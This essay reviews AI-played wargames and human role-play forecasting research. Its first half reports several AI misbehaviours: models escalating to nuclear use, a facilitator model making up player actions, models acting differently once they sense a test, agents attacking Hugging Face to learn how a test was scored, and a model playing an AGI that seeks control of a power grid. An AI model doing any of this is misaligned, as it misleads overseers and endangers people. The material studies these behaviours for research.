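GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of the six times it played a leader without a deadline, and in all eight times it played with one. If deadlines had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time, though that figure assumes independent results, and the two sides of a game GPT-5.2 played against itself are not really independent. Payne also points out that deadlines came with particular crises, so the crises may have caused part of the difference. In one game, Claude was close to winning on the eleventh turn of twelve and took GPT-5.2's earlier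 restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. A safety test that gave GPT-5.2 plenty of time would have missed this behavior.

Payne describes each model as having a personality. Claude is "a calculating hawk", GPT-5.2 is Jekyll and Hyde, and Gemini is "the madman" who treats unpredictability as a tool. The last label is somewhat doubtful, because the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. When Claude played that leader, it also wrote that its unpredictable reputation would keep the enemy guessing. Gemini did go further than the others and was the only model to choose all-out war. With only a few games in each role, it is hard to tell how much of this came from Gemini and how much from the character.

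### Goals or menus

League and Dawson expected similar results when they ran their own crisis game, in which two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, have an old border dispute. In the first version, the players avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without nuclear demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

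They ran each version only a few times and do not name the model. Their setup also differs from Payne's in two ways they consider important. The players set their own goals in the first two versions, and in all three they wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a list.

A goal can cause escalation by ruling out compromise. If a player must settle a border dispute on its own terms, every peaceful way out counts as a defeat. Payne's crises had this feature to some degree, since they all ended with a winner. The Azuristan games, where players also wrote their moves freely, support the same explanation. Rewriting the leaders' goals there raised the number of wars from one in 20 games to 14 in 20.

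A menu of actions can itself influence what players choose. It lists nuclear weapons every turn, so a player never has to think of them, and it may leave out the best compromise. Payne's ladder has options for giving in and for hitting harder, but a real settlement might involve joint patrols, a mediator or a trade in some unrelated matter, which don't fit naturally on a single ladder. His prompts also used terms from the literature on nuclear strategy, such as "escalation control" and "action rung", which may lead a model to write the way that literature does. However, listing the eight concessions did not lead any player to choose them.

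Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whose essay League and Dawson were answering, have a third explanation. They think models learn from much more writing about deterrence and coercion than about how crises calm down. If so, the tendency to escalate comes from the models' training and should appear in most games, whatever the rules.

League and Dawson propose a test that keeps the model version and the crisis fixed and varies only the two suspected causes, which gives four kinds of game. The percentages below are invented and show the share of games with nuclear use expected under each explanation.

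| Kind of game | If goals are the cause | If menus are the cause | If it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own goals, free moves | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Own goals, menu | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Set goal, free moves | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Set goal, menu | 80% | 80% | 80% |

All three explanations make the same predictions for the first and last rows, so comparing only those rows cannot separate them. Comparing League and Dawson's first version with Payne's tournament has roughly the same limitation. The explanations make different predictions for the middle rows. With 100 games of each kind, a difference of about 14 points between two rows would be hard to attribute to chance, whereas with five of each the difference would have to be around 60 points. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred games would be enough, and they put this study first on their list because it is cheap.

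The games should also be the same length, because a short game can look safer than a long one with identical players. Suppose each player has a 9% chance of using a nuclear weapon on any turn. In a two-player game of 16 turns, about the average in Payne's tournament, at least one player will use one 95% of the time. In a game of five turns, the figure is 61%.

If all four rows were high, Panda and Reddie's explanation would be better supported, though it might still apply only to that model. League and Dawson would then repeat the test with other models. Goals are currently the best-supported cause, since changing them changed the outcome both in League and Dawson's games and in Azuristan, and nobody has yet shown the same for menus.

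### Models in a seat at the table

People can also play against the models. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. NSI's prompt told the model to weigh Russia's objectives against the risks of escalation and pressure from Russian institutions, and to make one national decision each turn. The players therefore faced an opponent that never tired or stepped out of character. But NSI had decided in advance what Russia cares about, and the model worked out Russia's decisions from there.

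The CIA and In-Q-Tel have used models as advisers. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes an April 2025 game in which six people handled an international crisis, each with an AI assistant. They could choose among assistants such as the Pacifist, the Aggressor and the Tactician. Three quarters of survey respondents said the assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered, the kind of help Schelling hoped to get from an opponent. Probably only four people answered, since three quarters of six is not a whole number.

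The same team noticed a bias opposite to Payne's. In testing, the small model Mistral 7B often drifted towards negotiation, even when its persona called for something else. The larger GPT-3.5 did this less. So a game may turn out peaceful because the model is too weak to stay in character, and a more capable model will not necessarily play more peacefully.

In *AGI multi agent alignment simulation*, a project from May 2026, each language model plays the company that made it in a race to build AGI. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year, in which each company takes up to two of seven actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or damaging a competitor's reputation. The designers ran a few dozen three-turn games. The players could message one another and were always truthful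 about their actions. Games with more messages scored higher on the project's own measure of prosperity.

The players' scores combine a formula for resources with a mark for good behaviour. The players bought more computing power when the designers gave the formula more weight, and showed more restraint when good behaviour counted for more. This is further evidence that goals matter, this time with the menu of actions unchanged. The simulation therefore cannot be used to estimate how hard these companies would race, because the result depends on a weight that the designers chose. DeepSeek's model kept becoming more open and democratic than its instructions implied. The designers do not know why, but suspect that their setup encourages it.

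### Matrix games and an AI that plays an AGI

All these models play people or organisations. In *An AI playing an AGI*, a self-described "future history matrix game" listed in Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 10)*, a model instead plays the AGI, as the title indicates. A person has that role in the AI Futures Project's exercise.

A matrix game is an open-ended game in which players argue about what happens, and is unrelated to the payoff matrices of game theory. A player states an action, its intended result, and reasons it would succeed. The others give reasons it would fail, and the facilitator decides, often with dice. *Shall We Play a Game?*, a review by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues of 100 works on AI in such games, gives the example of *ISIS Crisis*, a matrix game about the Islamic State.

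Suppose the player acting as the AGI wants a government to let it run the national power grid. The player argues that the grid is short of engineers, that the AGI predicted last winter's blackout, and that a neighbouring country has already handed over its own grid. Another player objects that the union would strike, and a third objects that the AGI hid errors in a recent test. In a common version of the rules, each good reason for an action adds one to the roll of two dice, each good reason against it subtracts one, and the action succeeds if the total is seven or more. With three reasons for and two against, the AGI needs to roll six or more, which gives it a 72% chance.

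This format suits a role that nobody can play properly, because the model only has to claim an effect and defend it, not invent a superhuman plan. The other players can say what they find implausible. They also hear the model's reasons, whereas in the AI Futures Project's exercise the AI's player whispers a secret move to the facilitator. This openness is also a drawback, since an AGI that has to explain itself in public cannot deceive anyone about its moves unless the organisers allow secret arguments.

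A language model has an unfair advantage in such a game because it can always produce more reasons. In the example, two more acceptable reasons would raise the plan's chance of success from 72% to 92% without making the plan any better. The facilitator could limit every player to three reasons, or judge the strength of the reasons instead of counting them.

### Models as facilitators

Matlin and colleagues sort games by how much freedom the players have and, separately, by how much the facilitator has. In the board game Diplomacy, players can promise each other anything, but fixed rules determine what the armies do, so a program can referee it without error. In Snow Globe, the players and the facilitator both have freedom, and the facilitator has to invent the consequences of plans the designers did not foresee.

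Hogan and Brennen describe two common failures. Sometimes the facilitator repeats the previous round's events. At other times it changes the players' plans, usually by making up new ones and reporting them as things the players did. The second failure is worse because nobody objects in a game without people, so the false account enters the game's history and every later decision builds on it. An organiser can at least look for this by comparing the players' written plans with the account of the round.

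The AGI simulation also had simpler errors. It uses panels of three models to check that players stay within their budgets, judge their behaviour and update the world. In a comment, the designers report that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash struggled with the arithmetic, and that newer models fixed this. Ordinary code would be better for checking fixed limits. The choice of Claude, GPT and Gemini for the panels is harder to defend, because three of the four players have a model from their own family on the panel and DeepSeek does not.

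A model has time to work through every plan, while a human facilitator often does not, as one tester of The Endgame complained. In Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?*, the author played the United States during a zombie outbreak, in a game he had already played with a human referee. In the first round he announced a stimulus package for states that accept federal authority, a partnership with the countries of South-East Asia, and a talk-show appearance to ridicule an influencer spreading disinformation. The next round's invented newspapers covered all three. The stimulus ran into trouble, the partnership succeeded, and the influencer's reply ended in chaos.

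He then proposed the same kind of partnership to the African Union, and that succeeded too. Chatbots tend to agree with the people they talk to, so the facilitator may have been too lenient, though two successes don't prove it. An organiser could test this by occasionally submitting an absurd proposal to see whether the facilitator accepts it.

Language models play a smaller role at the US Army War College. According to War Room (2026), teachers discuss the students' moves and decide what happens, then use a model to help write up the results. The students get a short briefing immediately and a detailed report within an hour, and they can question the teachers about their decisions.

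### Is a model better evidence than a person?

A person who plays an AI has to guess how it would think. A language model is at least an AI itself, and future AIs will probably descend from today's models. The case for using a model as a player is strongest when it does the same job in the game as in life. If a government plans to take advice from a model in a crisis, it can test that model directly by putting it in a simulated crisis and seeing what it advises. League and Dawson think that games should study AI decision-makers just as they study human ones. An earlier essay in War on the Rocks argues that wargames produce human data, whose value lies partly in how players reach their decisions.

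The argument is weaker for Payne's games. His models were playing human leaders with given temperaments, rather than advising anyone or acting for themselves, so their choices don't show what the models themselves are inclined to do. The same goes for a model that plays an AGI. It was trained on many stories in which a powerful AI turns against its makers, and may simply continue the story. The people who take this role in the AI Futures Project's exercise know those stories too, but they can explain their choices afterwards. Models also give reasons, and Payne collected about 780,000 words of them, but League and Dawson caution that such reasoning can be inconsistent and falsely reported.

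They also saw a model repeat text from its training, which they call recitation. In their games about the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They suggest measuring recitation by starting from the exact historical situation and changing it a little more in each game until the model stops repeating history. This will be difficult for games about AGI, because there is no history to depart from, only fiction and forecasts, including AI 2027, which a model may now recite too.

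The language of the prompt may also affect how a model plays. League and Dawson cite research in *Nature* by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found that models give answers friendlier to the government of a country with tight control of the press when asked in that country's language. A model that plays China in English may therefore play an American idea of China, as most of the people in Intelligence Rising did.

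A model may also notice that it is in a game. Payne's players moved along a ladder of options in numbered turns against a "State Beta", which is little like what a president would face in a real crisis. A model that recognises the game can use nuclear weapons as lightly as RAND's mathematicians did, because nobody dies. Or it may think the game is a safety test and behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI's agents showed a related habit when they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how their test was scored.

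Researchers could present the same crisis to a model as a game with turns, as a defence ministry's request for advice, and as a stream of cables and news reports with no sign of a game. If the model recommends nuclear strikes in 60% of the games but in 5% of the ministry's requests, the higher figure is better evidence of how it plays than of how it would advise. If the figures are close, the game is stronger evidence of how it would advise, though they would also be close if the model recognised all three versions as tests.

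## Experiments on role-play and scenario-writing as ways of predicting

The crises in the games described so far never happened, so nobody can check whether the players did what real people would have done. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, avoided this problem by using real conflicts that had already ended. He described each conflict up to the point of decision, asked people what the parties would decide, and compared their answers with the actual decisions.

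Green had heard one story that made role-play look promising. In 1999 the New Zealand government split up its electricity company, and managers at a competitor, Contact Energy, role-played the new firms' managers to learn how those firms would trade. The behaviour in the game was so unlike what they expected that they ignored it. One of them later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". A single story is weak evidence, since people mainly remember the ignored warnings that come true.

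### Six conflicts and three methods

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared role-play with two other methods on six conflicts. Four came from earlier work by J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School. Green and Armstrong drew their descriptions from press reports, a book of business cases, a television documentary and people who had taken part, and disguised most of the conflicts so that nobody would recognise them. Each description came with a list of three to six decisions the parties might have made. Choosing at random from these lists would give the right answer 27% of the time on average.

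One group of participants, mostly students, read the description and chose the decision they thought most likely. Green calls this unaided judgement. A second group was made up of game theorists, who use mathematics to study how people should act when the result depends on what others do. Green wrote to 558 of them, and 21 sent predictions. Those 21 had a median of about six years' experience and spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict.

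The third set, also mostly students with no special knowledge of the conflict, made role-play forecasts. Each player first read a description of one role and had to stay in that role to the end. The player then read about the conflict and joined a group with one person for each role. In Green's own sessions, players wore name badges, introduced themselves in character, and could hold meetings or talk in private. Most groups had between half an hour and an hour. Each group's decision counted as one forecast, even when ten people had produced it. If time ran out, the players wrote down the decision they thought they would have reached.

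In a role-play, it matters that participants read their role before they read about the dispute. Green cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues on a legal dispute, in which participants learned which side's lawyer they would be before they read identical briefing papers. The two sides then disagreed about what a fair judgment would be, each leaning towards its own client. This bias would be unwelcome in a judge, but it is useful in a role-play because the real parties have it too, and an outside reader doesn't.

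### A football strike, worked through

One of Armstrong's four conflicts was the 1982 dispute between the owners of America's National Football League teams and the players, who wanted 55% of the league's revenue. The description used two magazine articles published before negotiations began. Participants could predict a long strike that would cancel at least half the regular season, a medium one that would cancel less than half, a short one that would affect only preseason games, or no strike.

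The players went on strike two games into the season, and the researchers scored a long strike as the right answer. Six of the ten role-play groups reached it, while 27% of the unaided judges and 29% of the game theorists chose it, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the game theorists (88%) predicted a strike, but they divided evenly between the three possible lengths. How long a strike lasts depends on when one side concedes. A person working alone has to guess this, while people playing the owners can refuse the union's offer and see how the union responds.

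The scoring of this conflict is open to question. The strike cut each team's season from sixteen games to nine, a loss of slightly less than half. By a strict count, the medium strike was the right answer. Scoring it that way would reduce role-play's result from 60% to at most 40% and leave the game theorists' result about the same. It would lower role-play's average over the eight conflicts that Green eventually used by between 2.5 and 7.5 points. Role-play would keep its lead, but one scoring decision can considerably change the result for a conflict with ten forecasts.

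### The hit rates

Averaged over the six conflicts, role-play was right 64% of the time, game theorists 37% and unaided judges 28%. The role-play figure comes from 933 people, who made 158 forecasts between them.

The game theorists did best, at 84%, on a case in which a drug company's board decides what to do about its product Panalba. The role-players got 76%. The conflict was between the company and its customers, but the role-play included only board members, who had a common purpose. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that the case therefore didn't test interaction and should be left out. He had said before Green's study that role-play suits interactions, but he excluded the case after seeing the results. Without it, the game theorists fell to 28%, the same as guessing.

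Green accepted the exclusion. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three new conflicts to the remaining five, along with more unaided forecasts. The table gives the combined results.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and the government, over financial support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
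| Football players and owners, over revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets, over distribution | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company resisting a takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company's managers, over new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee and employer, over a pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria, over the water of the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
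| Nurses and management, over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

With Panalba included, the averages over nine conflicts are 63% for role-play, 37% for game theorists and 31% for unaided judgement. Whether game theorists look better than students therefore depends on whether Panalba is excluded, but role-play's lead hardly changes.

That lead is unlikely to be luck. If role-play and game theorists were equally accurate, role-play would predict better in all eight conflicts only once in 2⁸ = 256 times. The result for any one conflict is much less certain. In the takeover, four of the ten role-play groups were right, and ten groups guessing at random would do at least that well 22% of the time.

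The result also differed from what people expected. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answers were 30% for novices' judgement, 40% for role-play and 50% for game theorists.

### Why several groups are better than one

An organiser who runs a role-play ten times can use the most common decision as the forecast. Green found that these forecasts were right for seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was right for three.

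Suppose each group has a 60% chance of reaching the real decision, and groups that miss it divide evenly between two other options. Among ten groups, the real decision will then be the most common one about 86% of the time. This works only if the groups make different mistakes. In the artists' dispute, they tended to make the same one. The government gave the artists what they demanded, but most groups settled on less, so running more groups would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

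It is also useful to record the less common decisions in role-plays. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between a forecasting institute and the publisher of its journal. Unaided judges gave a 12% chance that the talks would end with the contract cancelled, while 42% of the role-plays ended that way. The role-plays' main prediction, an agreement, was wrong, because the parties cancelled the contract. But the 42% figure would have given a negotiator good reason to prepare for a cancellation.

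These methods are fairly cheap. Green estimates that ten role-play forecasts with six students each, including a week for someone to write the description, would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time. Ten forecasts from game theorists would cost about the same.

### Objections from the commentaries

In commentaries published with Green's first study, Erev and colleagues, and separately Goodwin, suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. In response, Green looked up which conflicts game theorists had tried to predict in their publications. They included civil unrest, new competitors entering a market, disputes over a shared resource, and rivalry between a few parties who know each other well. The three conflicts he added in 2005 fit these types. Game theorists' predictions were right 39% of the time on these three, compared with 26% on the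 earlier five, but role-play predictions were right 63% of the time.

Eight conflicts is a small sample, and nobody can show that it is typical. Green chose conflicts for which information was easy to find, and he concedes that this may have excluded some where a mathematical analysis works well. He and Armstrong also checked whether the selection favoured cases that are unusually hard to judge. Role-play reduced errors by about half compared with the other methods in both easy and hard cases, so a bias toward hard cases doesn't seem to explain the result.

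The list of options is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in scenarios, because role-players didn't have to come up with the outcome themselves. They saw the list before they began and knew they would have to match their decision to one of the options. For six of the eight conflicts, researchers also compiled the list after the conflict was over, when they knew which decision had to be on it. For the football and nurses' disputes, they compiled it before the conflict ended, and role-play was right 60% and 82% of the time. It did no worse in these two disputes than in the other six, though two cases are too few to be conclusive.

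Real decisions don't always match one of the listed options. Green had five people rate each option from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast, and in three of the conflicts no option got a median rating of 10. On this scale, role-play averaged 6.6, game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1, so the ranking stays the same when near misses get credit.

Green asked the game theorists how they had reached their predictions, and five economics students rated the answers from 0 to 10 for knowledge and use of game theory. The average was 2.6 for knowledge and 2.2 for use. Predictions that showed more knowledge were right 48% of the time and the others 33%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Six of the experts who declined to take part wrote that such problems were not a suitable use of game theory, and four wrote that they had too little information. Green defends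 the study as a test of what game theorists do when somebody brings them a practical problem. That is a fair thing to test, but it isn't a test of game theory itself, and in 2005 he agreed that nobody had formally tested predictions from game-theoretic models against these conflicts.

A 2016 blog post, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability*, summarises two further commentaries. Bolton objected that designing a role-play takes some game theory, since someone has to decide who the parties are and what they can do. This is true of the design, but the game theorists received the same roles and options as everyone else and did half as well. Wright suggested that people have plenty of experience with quarrels and settlements but don't see that it applies to an unfamiliar case until they are in the middle of it. He proposed stopping a role-play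 shortly before the end and asking each player to predict the real outcome. If the players did well, the benefit would come from what playing teaches them, and an author might get it by playing a game before writing.

In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) replied that none of the objections threatened his conclusion, and invited supporters of game theory to repeat the study. Replication by others would be valuable because the evidence comes from so few, closely connected researchers. Armstrong had collected the role-play data for four of the first six conflicts. He also expected reviewers to reject Green's paper on the study, so with the editor's permission he promised Green that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to their concerns. He then wrote a favourable commentary on the paper and later became Green's co-author. Armstrong says that game theorists did not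 respond when he asked them to suggest conflicts of their own.

### Imagining every side alone

The later comparison in Green and Armstrong's *Role Thinking* (2011) is the most relevant to narrative forecasts. The paper tested the common advice to put oneself in the other side's shoes. Participants thought about how each party would see the situation and then predicted the decision without interacting with anyone, a method the researchers call role thinking. The study used nine conflicts and two groups of participants: 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom the researchers counted as experts, and 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour.

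| Method | Forecasts | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 28% |
| Role thinking by novices | 107 | 33% |
| Role thinking by experts | 101 | 31% |
| Role-play by novices | Not given in the abstract | 60% |

With about a hundred forecasts, guessing alone would give a result within nine points of 28% about 19 times out of 20, so neither kind of role thinking can be distinguished from guessing.

An author who writes both the American president and the Chinese one is doing something close to role thinking. If authors were no better at it than these students, their errors would compound over a story. Suppose a plot depends on three such decisions in a row. The probabilities multiply as in the earlier example of a ten-step story, but each one is much lower here. With a 33% chance of getting each decision right, the author gets all three right about 4% of the time, compared with about 22% if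 the chance is 60%.

Scenario writers may predict better than the participants in the experiment, who were judging unfamiliar disputes from a few pages. The team behind AI 2027 knew its subject and spent months on the story. But Green's other results suggest that knowledge helps less than one would think. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. The experts did little better than the novices, neither group did much better than guessing, and experts with long experience were no more accurate than those with less.

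Role-plays may also predict better than a single author's study because they involve more people. In his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green (2003) found no sign that collaborating made forecasts more accurate. This suggests that the roles and the interaction are the cause, though it doesn't separate their effects. A cleaner experiment would have groups of the same size discuss a conflict, once with each person defending one party and once with everyone considering all the parties.

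The largest difference between role thinking and writing a scenario is that a scenario's author works towards the outcome step by step, writing an offer, then the reply to it, then the reply to that. Along the way, the author can notice that a character has no reason to accept. The author is in a sense playing out the interaction alone. StanislavKrym skipped this in AI 202X, where DeepCent's AI accepts the Angels' terms without bargaining. The policy test recommended by the AI Futures Project is meant to make authors do it. Nobody in these experiments wrote out a conflict move by move, so the results don't show whether doing so gets an author closer to 33% or to 60%.

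A person working alone can also improve their forecasts without role-playing. In the thesis, experts who listed similar past conflicts and based their forecasts on how those ended were right 45% of the time. Green and Armstrong developed this method in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004) because people often use analogies but rarely in an orderly way. Someone forecasting a strike or a corporate takeover can choose from hundreds of earlier cases. Someone writing a scenario about superintelligence can compare it with arms races and new technologies, but has no past case in which one of the parties was an AI.

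### The same test with language models

Researchers could repeat Green's experiments with language models for very little money, and could separate causes that are hard to separate with people. One copy of a model would read a description of a conflict and predict the outcome after considering every side. Several copies of the same model would each take a role and negotiate. Since every copy would have the same knowledge, any difference in accuracy between the two methods would have to come from how the model used it.

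The studies in the previous section don't answer this question, because neither Lamparth and colleagues nor Payne had a real decision to compare their results with. Human experts may be wrong about what a government would do, and so may a model that closely resembles them.

The conflicts Green used are no longer suitable because he put the descriptions on his website and published the outcomes, so a model may have been trained on the answers. Researchers would need more conflicts, and these would have to be still in progress or have ended after the model's training data did. If the true accuracy rates were 33% and 60%, a simple comparison would need about 50 conflicts for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

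### How detail changes a probability

Other experiments have studied narratives, and these concern readers as much as authors. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, on how people judge the probability of two things happening together. They had given one of their problems to 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations, both in 1983.

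The second event can't be more probable than the first, because every case of it is also a case of the first. But the average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the invasion with the suspension. An invasion supplies a reason for breaking off relations, which makes the suspension easier to believe in.

Each analyst saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. Readers of a scenario also see only one version, the detailed one, in which a theft leads to a race and the race leads to a reckless decision. They rarely estimate how likely the reckless decision was without the theft. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, people made the mistake much less often when they had to say how many out of 100 individuals fitted each description. A reader can do something similar by imagining 100 possible futures and counting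 how many still fit the scenario after each step.

The Istanbul experiment shows that the two estimates were inconsistent, but not which was wrong. Analysts who were asked only about the suspension may have forgotten about Poland and underestimated the risk, in which case a scenario would have corrected them.

There is good evidence that people overlook possibilities in this way. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed whole branches, people should have moved the missing probability to the line for all other causes, but they moved only a small part of it there and gave most of it to the branches they could still see. Writing out a path puts it in view, and a game can add paths that would never have occurred to the writer, which was Schelling's point.

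### What scenario exercises did to experts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting predictions from political experts, tested whether scenarios help experts predict. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reports exercises in which experts worked through branching scenarios, such as whether Quebec would leave Canada, and gave probabilities for the possible outcomes.

The scenario exercises made the experts open to more outcomes, but the experts raised the probabilities of the new outcomes without lowering the others enough. Their probabilities added up to well over 100%, even though only one of the outcomes could happen, and their forecasts got worse. The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and are otherwise the better forecasters. The hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, were harder to mislead because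 they dismissed scenarios that didn't fit that idea.

To see how this happens with invented numbers, suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that a country stays roughly as it is, a 25% chance that things improve and a 25% chance that they get worse. She then writes several stories about each kind of change. They all seem possible, so she raises the last two figures to 40% and 45%, which brings the total to 135%. She can divide everything by 1.35 to get back to 100%, but the chance that little changes then drops from 50% to 37% because stories about change are easier to write, even though she has read nothing that makes stability less likely.

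So a scenario can correct a probability that was too low or inflate one that was already right, and the writer can't tell which has happened from how convincing the story feels. If she makes her probabilities add up to 100%, she at least has to say which outcome has become less likely. Tetlock also found that experts who imagined how history might have gone otherwise were less inclined to believe they had known the result all along.

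His warning applies most directly to collections of scenarios and to stories with many branches. Kokotajlo proposes countering the false certainty of AI 2027 by having more people write scenarios. Someone who reads twenty of them will probably stop treating any one as inevitable, but may believe that each of ten disasters has a one-in-five chance of being the one that ends the story, even though those chances add up to 200%.

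### From past conflicts to AI

Green's best results came from conflicts much like some of those in AI games. In one, Iraq and Syria were moving troops to their border when Saudi Arabia brought them together, and nine of the ten groups of students predicted that Syria would let more water through. In a 2001 chapter, Armstrong found role playing most effective when two parties in conflict are responding to large changes, which would also describe the US and Chinese governments in most AI scenarios. If those governments were negotiating a pause next month, with three or four possible outcomes, it would be sensible to have ten groups role-play the talks.

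Most AI scenarios require much more than that. The parties in Green's conflicts were all human, and so were the players. A student who has never led a union still knows what it is like to feel cheated, and can draw on that in the role without having to work it out. A person who plays Agent-4 has no experience of being an AI, and may wrongly play it with human pride or fear. Nobody can yet compare a language model's choices in that role with the decisions of a superhuman AI, because no such AI exists.

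Green's participants also chose from lists of possible decisions. In the AI Futures Project's game, nobody had listed the lie detectors as a possibility, yet they changed both the treaty and the presidency. A forecast with four options, made before that game, would probably have left out what the players did. The experiments show that role-play is good for picking the real decision from a list that includes it, but they did not measure how often participants could come up with such a list themselves.

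Each of Green's conflicts also ended in one decision, while an AI scenario runs for years and depends on facts that no negotiator controls. Ten groups acting out a meeting between chief executives can't discover when an AI will be able to do its own research. Someone has to supply that date, and if it is wrong, the players may predict every human reaction correctly and still get the future wrong.

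Unlike AI 2027, a game set in the future usually produces no predictions that can be checked, but its organisers could add a round that produces some. Before the main game, the same players could act out a real dispute that is due to be settled within weeks, such as a vote on an AI law or a contract between a company and a ministry, and record the outcome they reach. After thirty or forty such disputes, the organisers would know whether people playing AI executives and officials predict the outcomes better than people who only think about the disputes.
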